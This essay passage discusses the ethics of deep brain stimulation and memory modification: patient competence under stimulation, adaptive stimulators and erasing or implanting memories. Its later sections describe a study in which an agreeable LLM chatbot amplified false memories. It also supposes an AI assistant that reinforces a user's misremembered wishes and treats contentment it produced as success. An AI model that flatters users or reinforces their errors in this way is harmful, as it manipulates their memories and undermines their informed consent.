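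Pugh's *No going back?* (2019) treats the mania as a transformative experience, one the man could not have imagined beforehand. Because the doctors could reverse it, he had lived in both conditions by the time he chose between them. The woman considering adoption can't try parenthood and then go back, so he knew more than she could about what each option would be like. He still had to judge both lives by the values he held while lucid.

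His choice resembles a Ulysses contract, since he agreed to a confinement that he might resist once manic. But his doctors could reduce the current from time to time and ask whether he still agreed. They had good reason to, because otherwise a decision from one lucid interval could bind him for life. Other competent patients can change their minds about treatment, but he could do so only if someone made him lucid again.

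The patient had the capacity to decide in only one of the two conditions, so that was the condition in which to ask him. If he had been competent in both and had given different answers, capacity would not have settled which answer to follow.

### How often stimulation changes people

Such dramatic cases are rare, but milder changes are more common. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* (2021) reviewed the records of 82 patients and found that stimulation had elevated mood in nine of them (11 per cent). The episodes began during or shortly after a change of settings and lasted from minutes to months. They rarely met the criteria for mania or for hypomania, its milder form.

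Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked patients with Parkinson's, before surgery, which three characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their carers rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months afterward. By six months, 23 of the 49 patients rated at least one characteristic meaningfully higher, and 4 rated at least one meaningfully lower. The carers' ratings were similar, with gains in 21 patients and losses in 4.

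This is reassuring, partly because the patients chose what to measure before the treatment could affect what they cared about. But the study had no comparison group, and it could have missed changes that nobody had worried about beforehand.

Patients and the people close to them don't always agree so well. In a 2015 study, C. J. Lewis and colleagues interviewed 27 patients with Parkinson's and their caregivers. About one in five patients noticed a change in their own personality, while more than two in five caregivers noticed a change in the patient's. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues asked 17 patients and their close relatives to look back on how the patient had changed since starting DBS. Eight patients said they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives said the patient had become less so. The study had no untreated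 patients for comparison, so it can't separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease or ageing.

Psychiatric treatment aims to change how someone thinks and feels. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 people receiving deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, an illness of intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged as people, and one felt less herself. Some who felt more themselves overall still found particular changes alien, for example in their sex drive or assertiveness. The researchers picked participants for variety, so these figures don't show how common each experience is.

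One participant, called Adrian in the paper, had lived with anxiety and compulsions for 45 to 50 years. He often wondered who he would have been without them, and was sure he would have been a completely different person. Patients like him may have no healthy adult self from before the illness to consult.

The participants were also judging the treatment while receiving it. De Haan and colleagues worry that if stimulation makes someone more impulsive and less reflective, it may also make them less able to notice this, just as drunk people rarely see their drunkenness as a problem. They suggest asking relatives too, but relatives may never have known the patient without the illness, and may dislike a change because of how it affects their own relationship with the patient.

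### Whether ethicists exaggerated

In 2018, Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that ethicists had written far more about personality change after deep brain stimulation than the evidence justified. Only 8 of the 64 first-hand studies they reviewed gave significant evidence of a link, and none of those had a control group. A patient might seem different because it is hard to adjust to a sudden recovery, or because Parkinson's had been hiding an existing psychiatric problem. They also worried that speculation about lost identities could put people off a treatment that would help them.

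Gilbert's team pointed out that the studies reporting changes covered only 168 of roughly 150,000 people with implants. Critics replied that nobody had asked the others. In an earlier study by Gilbert, nearly half of the patients interviewed said they felt some estrangement from themselves. Bluhm and Cabrera (2021), in *It's Not Just Counting that Counts*, objected that Gilbert's team had neglected important questions besides how often these changes occur.

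Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that the changes seem fairly rare but doubted that better trials could always identify their cause. Suppose a woman moves more easily and becomes bolder when the current is on, and both changes disappear when it is off. The current may have made her bolder directly, or she may be bolder because she can move more easily. To find out, researchers would need to compare her with similar patients who had improved as much without DBS, but there are few of these because DBS is often a last resort. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the field's weaknesses.

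Pugh and colleagues argue that the cause of the changes matters less than whether they are important to the patient. That seems right for a doctor who has to help her live with them, but the cause still matters to anyone who judges a change by how it came about. If the woman is bolder because she no longer fears falling, she has a reason for her new attitude, and she may have none if the current made her bold directly.

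One well-described case can be enough to show that a rule about whose judgement counts gives no answer, or a bad one, although Gilbert and his co-authors were right that a few striking cases can't establish how often DBS changes people.

### Asking in both states

Meier and D'Sa propose that when a patient with a stimulator seems unable to make a medical decision, doctors should routinely switch the stimulator from on to off, or from off to on, at least once to see whether the patient can then decide. Neither state is always better. Their hypothetical patient Margaret has epilepsy and can reason about complex treatment only when the stimulator is on, because it prevents her seizures.

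They would have the doctor offer to ask an already competent patient again in the other state. Another invented patient, Ruth, has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. She can have a fairly simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that would try to remove it. She is competent whether the current is on or off. When it is on, her mood is low and the harder operation seems too much to bear, but she feels able to face it when the current is off.

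Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to resolve such a conflict. The table covers a case in which Ruth's current is usually on and her doctors first ask her while it is on.

| Approach | What Ruth's doctors would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer she gives in her usual state | The simpler operation | Her settings may change later, and her preferences with them |
| Follow her latest answer | The harder operation | It may come from a state she is seldom in |
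| Follow her earliest answer | The simpler operation | She has had the least time to learn and think, and the law lets competent patients revise their decisions |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | Whatever she decides after reading them | It takes a lot of time, and she still reads them in one state or the other |
| Redesign the options until both answers agree | A treatment she accepts in both states | There may be no such treatment, or she may be left with little real choice |

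Following Ruth's earliest or latest answer makes the result depend on the order of her appointments. If she had first come with the current off, each rule would give the opposite result. Whoever controls the switch could also choose which of her answers counts. For example, a surgeon who favoured the harder operation could stop asking as soon as she agreed to it.

### Why there is no neutral Ruth to ask

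Meier and D'Sa expect that showing Ruth her own earlier reasons would give the most detailed picture of what she wants. The doctor would write down her reasons word for word, change the stimulator's state, wait, and ask her to decide and explain herself again. She would read her earlier reasons only after giving the new ones.

But she would be reading her gloomy reasons in a confident mood. To treat both states equally, the doctor would have to switch the current back on and show her the confident reasons while her mood was low. If her answers still differed, Ruth could not choose between them from a neutral state, because she is always either stimulated or not. She may also be unable to separate the current's effect from her own reasoning, since patients often experience the two as a single train of thought.

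A doctor could try to judge which answer fits better with the story of Ruth's life, but most doctors don't know a patient well enough to do this. A relative may know her well enough, but would bring their own views into her decision.

Meier and D'Sa argue that a stimulator can become part of who someone is over the years, so the answer the patient gives with the current off is not necessarily the authentic one. They decline to rank the five approaches, because that would require choosing between rival theories of authenticity.

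The check is useful even without such a theory. If Ruth gives the same answer both times, her doctors can be fairly confident that the current doesn't explain it. If she gives different answers, she learns that her view of the risks changes with her mood, and she can allow for that in either state. She could also say, in both states, which answer she wants her doctors to follow. She might contradict herself again, but people can often agree on how to settle a question even when they disagree about the answer.

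Competent patients can refuse the check, and Meier and D'Sa think those who refuse should keep their right to decide. The check is also less suitable for people who have DBS for a psychiatric illness, because switching off the stimulation could leave them in extreme distress or make them dangerous to themselves or others.

### When switching off doesn't bring the person back

The bioethicists Devan Stahl, Laura Cabrera and Tyler Gibb doubt that DBS is reversible. Inserting electrodes can cause lasting damage, and some effects continue after the current is switched off. They therefore want psychiatric DBS to have the same legal safeguards as operations that destroy brain tissue.

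Pugh accepts that DBS isn't wholly reversible but argues that many of its effects are controllable, at least in the short term. Pugh distinguishes controllable effects, which patients and doctors can choose to end, from those that merely go away, like a cold. This control lets a patient find out what stimulation is like before deciding whether to continue, and stop if a side effect is worse than expected. Some patients with movement disorders have kept the benefits after the current stopped, perhaps because the brain had reorganised itself, but only after more than four and a half years of stimulation. Pugh thinks this gives patients plenty of time to stop before then.

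*Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mosley, Marsh and colleagues, 2018) describes a case that shows how this control can fail. A 64-year-old factory supervisor had DBS for Parkinson's disease, and his long-standing depression lifted at once. He became talkative and sociable, but also more likely to speak angrily. He and his wife strongly resisted any adjustment to the stimulation. "I'm deadly worried about going back to being depressed and anxious," he said.

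Nine months after the operation, doctors activated a second contact on one electrode to treat his remaining movement symptoms. Within about a week of his going home, his family reported that he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to return for an adjustment. Police then stopped him for dangerous driving, and doctors found him severely manic. He believed that his clinicians were conspiring with senior police officers, and he threatened to kill his wife.

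The doctors switched off the stimulator. His Parkinson's symptoms returned immediately, but the mania continued, and he spent six weeks in hospital on medication. He and his family then asked the doctors to restore the current, which they did gradually, and his good mood returned without the mania. He never accepted that he had been psychiatrically ill or that stimulation had contributed.

Mosley and colleagues knew of no earlier case of mania lasting so long after the current stopped, so such cases are probably rare. But this one undermines the two-state check, because asking the man again after a few hours would not have reached the person he was before. His approval was also a poor guide, since he welcomed the first change and never recognised the second as an illness. His family could tell the two apart, and raised the alarm about the second after welcoming the first.

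Reversibility also depends on someone deciding to switch the stimulator off. Pugh and colleagues contrast DBS with pills. A patient on pills decides every day whether to take the next one, often when the last has partly worn off. A stimulator often runs continuously, so a patient has to actively decide to stop it, and may be under its influence when deciding.

Where breaks are safe, this strengthens the case for trials that end by themselves, like Alice's three months on the calming drug.

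### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Conventional stimulators stay at the settings a doctor chooses. Adaptive ones also record brain signals and adjust the current in response, within limits doctors set. In February 2025, American regulators approved an adaptive system from Medtronic for Parkinson's disease.

*Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020) reports interviews with researchers who worked on such devices about the ethical problems they foresaw. Thirty per cent raised unwanted effects on personality and identity, including mania in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. These effects are especially hard to manage when a patient doesn't recognise that their mental state is causing problems. The interviews don't measure how often such effects occur.

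Stimulation that adjusts itself complicates the two-state check. If the current rises and falls during the day, "on" is no longer a single state, and a patient's willingness to take risks could in principle shift during a consultation. A doctor could fix the current for important conversations and repeat the questions at another level, but the patient might then give three or four different answers, and her usual state would cover a range of current levels.

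Adaptive devices also change what a patient consents to. Someone with a conventional stimulator can try a setting and then accept or reject it. With an adaptive device, she accepts a rule for changing the settings, and she may not notice when it acts. For Parkinson's disease, that rule can follow signals linked to movement, so any change in her mood is a side effect. A psychiatric device that adjusted itself to signals of how content she was would have the same flaw as Alice's assistant, because contentment it had produced would count as a sign that it was working. She and her doctors would need to agree in advance how far it may change her mood, and who else should judge whether it has gone too far.

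## What changing a person's memories does to their say

Ruth, the cancer patient with a stimulator, may give her doctors two conflicting answers, but she can remember giving both. A treatment that changes memories can take away that ability. To judge whether a change was good for her, a person has to compare her life before and after it, and she knows the earlier life mostly through memory. If she has forgotten it, she can sincerely approve of how she is now, but she knows less about the change than a friend who watched it happen.

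The contented Alice can at least recall that she once asked for help with her diet. If she had forgotten this, her assistant could still offer to help her go back, but she wouldn't know what she would be going back to. People forget old wishes in ordinary life and often misremember their pasts. Leuenberger (2022) points out in *Memory Modification and Authenticity* that memory modification, unlike ordinary forgetting, would give people direct control over what they forget. It would also give some of that control to whoever carries it out.

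### Weakening the fear in a memory

No established treatment erases one chosen memory. The closest is propranolol, a common heart drug. Stress hormones strengthen the memory of a frightening event while the brain stores it, and propranolol blocks their effect. When people took the drug shortly before or after such an event, the memory later caused them less stress, but they still knew what had happened.

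Most trauma victims ask for help long after the event, when the brain has already stored the memory. Researchers hoped that recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable again, so that a drug could still weaken it. In 2009 Merel Kindt and colleagues taught 60 volunteers to expect an electric shock when they saw a picture of a spider. The next day, some of them took propranolol before seeing the picture again. By the third day the picture no longer made these volunteers startle more than usual, although they still knew that a shock had followed it.

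Later results conflict. *Personality and authenticity in light of the memory-modifying potential of optogenetics* (Zawadzki and Adamczyk, 2021) cites studies in which propranolol, given while the memory was unstable, worked no better than a placebo for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), an illness in which memories of a terrible event keep returning against the person's will. Leuenberger also notes that researchers could not replicate the drug's effect at this later stage.

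A 2018 trial by Alain Brunet and colleagues was more encouraging. Once a week for six weeks, sixty adults with PTSD took propranolol or a placebo and then recalled their trauma. Symptoms fell further in the propranolol group. But the drug may have left the stored memory unchanged and instead interfered with recall or helped patients learn something new.

Zawadzki and Adamczyk say that drugs like propranolol make a memory less painful but leave the person able to recall it. A patient who has taken propranolol can therefore still compare before with after. Tan and Lim (2020), in *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies*, overstate the evidence when they describe propranolol as having erased memories.

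### What researchers have done in animals

Researchers can do much more to the memories of mice and rats. In optogenetics, they genetically modify chosen brain cells to respond to light, then switch them on or off through an optical fibre.

In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues used this method to give mice a false memory. They let the mice explore a harmless box and tagged the brain cells that were active there. The next day they put the mice in a different box and shocked their feet while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. They did not freeze in the same way in a third box, so they had not just become more fearful in general.

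A year later, Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues switched off a fear memory in rats by weakening the connections between the cells involved, then brought it back by strengthening those connections. Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu, in *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, describe another method, in which scientists erased mice's memories of painful events by making the mice produce too much of one protein.

These experiments show that memories depend on particular cells and connections that scientists can manipulate, but not that anyone could manipulate a person's memory of a wedding or an assault. Freezing is the only sign of what the mouse remembers, and the mouse can't report whether it recalls the box or just feels afraid. The method also requires inserting foreign genes and, in most versions, implanting fibres in the brain.

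### False memories from chatbots and edited pictures

Human researchers can give people false memories without any of this equipment. In a well-known experiment, psychologists convinced a quarter of participants that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and 35 per cent in a larger replication. In a later analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants in total, the average was about 30 per cent.

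Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot could give people false memories. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had come on foot.

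One group answered the questions on a form, and another answered a scripted chatbot. The third group talked to a language model chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. The researchers then counted how many of the five false details people remembered as real.

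| How people answered the misleading questions | False memories straight afterwards (out of 5) | False memories a week later (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer them | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| On a form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| To a scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| To an agreeable AI chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Within a week, the gap between people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot and the first group narrowed from 1.28 to 0.82. It narrowed because the first group, who had never seen the misleading questions, made more mistakes as time passed. The people who had talked to the chatbot did not recover, and they stayed more confident in their false memories than the first group.

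This chatbot was following an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots distort memories. But Cheng and colleagues found that many models tend to agree with their users, and an assistant that agrees with whatever someone half remembers could have a similar effect.

AI-edited pictures can give people false memories too. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked through 24 photographs and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw the photographs again, either unchanged or in one of three AI-made versions, with a label telling everyone that this second set was enhanced. For some groups, AI had changed a detail in half of the photographs, for example by altering a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. When asked about the originals of these 12, people who had seen them unchanged had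 2.3 false memories on average. Those who had seen the edited versions had 3.8, and those who had seen AI-generated videos of the edited versions had 4.6.

Participants saw both sets within minutes, so some may have mixed the two up. Nobody retested the participants later. The pictures also showed strangers and public events, not the participants' own lives. Neither experiment tested whether an AI can make people misremember what they used to want, the kind of false memory that would matter most to Alice.

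### A survivor who has forgotten what she asked for

Suppose a clinic could safely do in people what Nabavi's team did in rats. Nadia survived a violent attack and has relived it almost every night for six years. In that time she has founded a helpline for other victims. She asks the clinic to erase her memory of the attack. She also asks it to erase her memory of the request, so that she won't spend her life wondering what she has lost. When she finds a bill from the clinic three years later, she is happy and still runs the helpline but can't say why she started it.

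How well she can judge the treatment depends on what it removed.

| What the treatment removes | What Nadia can still compare |
|---|---|
| Only the fear | Nearly everything, since she remembers the attack and knows that it used to terrify her |
| The attack, but not her request | Much less, but she knows that she chose to forget something |
| The attack and her request | Nothing, until she finds the bill |

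*The normativity of memory modification* (Liao and Sandberg, 2008) discusses five concerns about such treatments: truthfulness, fitting moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. All five apply to Nadia. She has a false picture of her past and can't resent her attacker. She doesn't understand why she does her work, so she can't decide whether her reasons still hold. If the police catch the man, she can't testify.

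Even so, Liao and Sandberg conclude that people may decide for themselves, as long as they don't harm others or themselves in certain ways and have no duty to keep the memory. If Nadia is the only witness, she may have to wait until after the trial. *Erasing traumatic memories* gives more weight to other people's interests, which it argues can sometimes override personal autonomy.

Erler (2010), in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, asks whether people who modify their memories go on to live authentic lives, and uses four examples:

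- Lady Macbeth, who helped to murder a king, erases the memory or dulls her guilt.
- Liz, whose classmates bullied her at school, dulls her memories of it and forgives them, although they never apologised.
- A violent criminal lets doctors replace his memories of childhood abuse and erase those of his worst crimes, in exchange for parole.
- Solomon, a journalist, takes drugs to improve his memory and finds that he can't forget his smallest failures.

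Only Solomon would fail Frankfurt's test, because the others wholeheartedly want what they get. Erler thinks all four end up living inauthentically. In Erler's view, a person's true self consists of the traits, commitments and dispositions that actually shape her life, whether or not she likes them. Editing a memory can make her unfaithful to that self by giving her a false picture of her life, or by cutting her off from a feeling she has good reason to have. Solomon's trouble is only a side effect, and better drugs might avoid it.

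Nadia's treatment falsifies her past, but Erler accepts that other considerations can outweigh truth. Erasing a victim's memories might be permissible if neither therapy nor propranolol could relieve the suffering enough. That justification doesn't apply to Lady Macbeth, because her guilt fits what she did. Nadia's happiness three years later doesn't settle whether her choice was authentic, since Liz ends up happier too.

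The verdict on Liz is the weak point, because Erler grants that her easy-going friend Sonya, who forgave similar treatment, is just as reasonable. If both responses are reasonable, it is hard to see why Liz should keep hers just because she already has it. *Erasing traumatic memories* objects more broadly that cognitive science is undermining the idea of a stable core self that anyone could be true to. This objection is less damaging, because the true self Erler describes can change over a lifetime.

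Leuenberger would probably accept Liz's choice to dull her memories. On this account, an authentic person has a life story that fits the facts, is coherent and shows clearly who she is. Liz could lose the vivid images and feelings and still know what her classmates did and why she resented them.

Nadia has also lost the facts that explained her helpline. Leuenberger thinks a person who remembers having a memory erased can at least account for the gap, so erasing the memory of the request too left Nadia worse off. Erasing her memory of the attack soon after it happened would have disrupted her life story less, because she had not yet built so much on it. But removing a crippling memory can help someone become who she wants to be, and losing the memory of a crime may threaten a victim's identity less than a perpetrator's.

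But Nadia's sister and colleagues still remember the attack. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, argues that people work out who they are partly with others, who can accept or reject the story they tell about themselves. The main example is a fictional story inspired by the life of Tarana Burke, who started the #MeToo movement. In it, an activist whose campaign grew out of childhood abuse has her memories of the abuse treated. She then becomes a corporate lawyer, and the people around her want the activist back.

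Treatment could free such a person from a memory that had dominated her life, but it could also make her more dependent on people who know her past better than she does. If Nadia's colleagues want her to stay at the helpline, they can choose which parts of the story to tell her. She may also still panic at a stranger's voice without knowing why, because the fear may be stored separately from the memory of the event.

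Tan and Lim argue that the earlier Nadia has authority over the decision, while the later Nadia has authority over the life that follows. In their view, if the earlier Nadia chose freely and knew the likely consequences, the choice was valid, and the later Nadia must accept herself as the new true self even if she regrets the choice. They compare her to a chess player who sees, after moving, that the move will lose the game but is still responsible for it.

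The comparison works if Nadia remembers asking for the treatment. A chess player can look at the board and recall why the move seemed good, but Nadia doesn't know she made a decision, so she can't accept or regret it until she finds the bill. The earlier Nadia's consent is also in doubt, because Tan and Lim accept that intrusive memories may stop some patients from properly understanding what they are agreeing to. Doctors can't solve this by waiting until the memory no longer troubles her, because by then she wouldn't need the treatment.

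If the clinic could restore the memory, as Nabavi's team did in rats, doctors could ask Nadia in both states, as they can with Ruth. But restoring it would make her relive the attack, which she paid to avoid.

These accounts mostly allow Nadia's treatment, for different reasons, but none fully settles what the clinic should tell her when she rings about the bill. The earlier Nadia asked it to keep quiet, but the later Nadia is competent and is now asking. The earlier request is a good reason not to volunteer the story, but it does little to justify lying to her. The clinic could tell her that she chose to forget something painful and asked not to be reminded, then let her decide whether to hear the rest.

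### Erasing and implanting, with and without consent

Now suppose Nadia never went to a clinic, and her attacker erased the memory himself. She is as happy and ignorant as she would have been after the clinic. None of the arguments for letting her decide applies, because she decided nothing, and her contentment doesn't excuse him. Her failure to complain isn't evidence that she doesn't mind, since he erased her memory of what she would have complained about.

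A person is more likely to notice an erased memory than an implanted one. Nadia has a gap in her life story, which can prompt her to ask questions, whereas a false memory fills such a gap with something that didn't happen. Leuenberger observes that a false memory may even make a person's story more coherent, but thinks that choosing to deceive oneself in this way still goes against the ideal of knowing oneself. Erasing a memory can also create a false belief. If Lady Macbeth erased her memory of the murder, she would believe she had no part in it.

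Some people might consent to an implanted memory. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that AI could help people remember a hard time more gently, for instance by making a gloomy day look sunny in an old photograph. This seems fairly harmless if the person asks for the edit and keeps the original. The edit is more troubling if a phone makes it automatically and saves only the new version, because the owner then has no original to check her memory against.

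An implanted memory could also make it seem that someone had consented when they hadn't. If a clinic gave Nadia a false memory of asking for treatment, she would sincerely report that she had agreed beforehand and was glad afterwards, even though the clinic had never asked her. An AI assistant might do something similar, though cruder, through conversation alone. If Alice vaguely recalls that she never cared much about her diet, an assistant that agrees and adds a few convincing details could make her more certain of it.

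If a change may have altered a person's memory, her recollection of agreeing to it is not enough to prove that she did. She needs a record from before the change, such as a signed request or a letter in her own handwriting. Someone who gains nothing from the change should keep the record, and her AI assistant should not hold the only copy.
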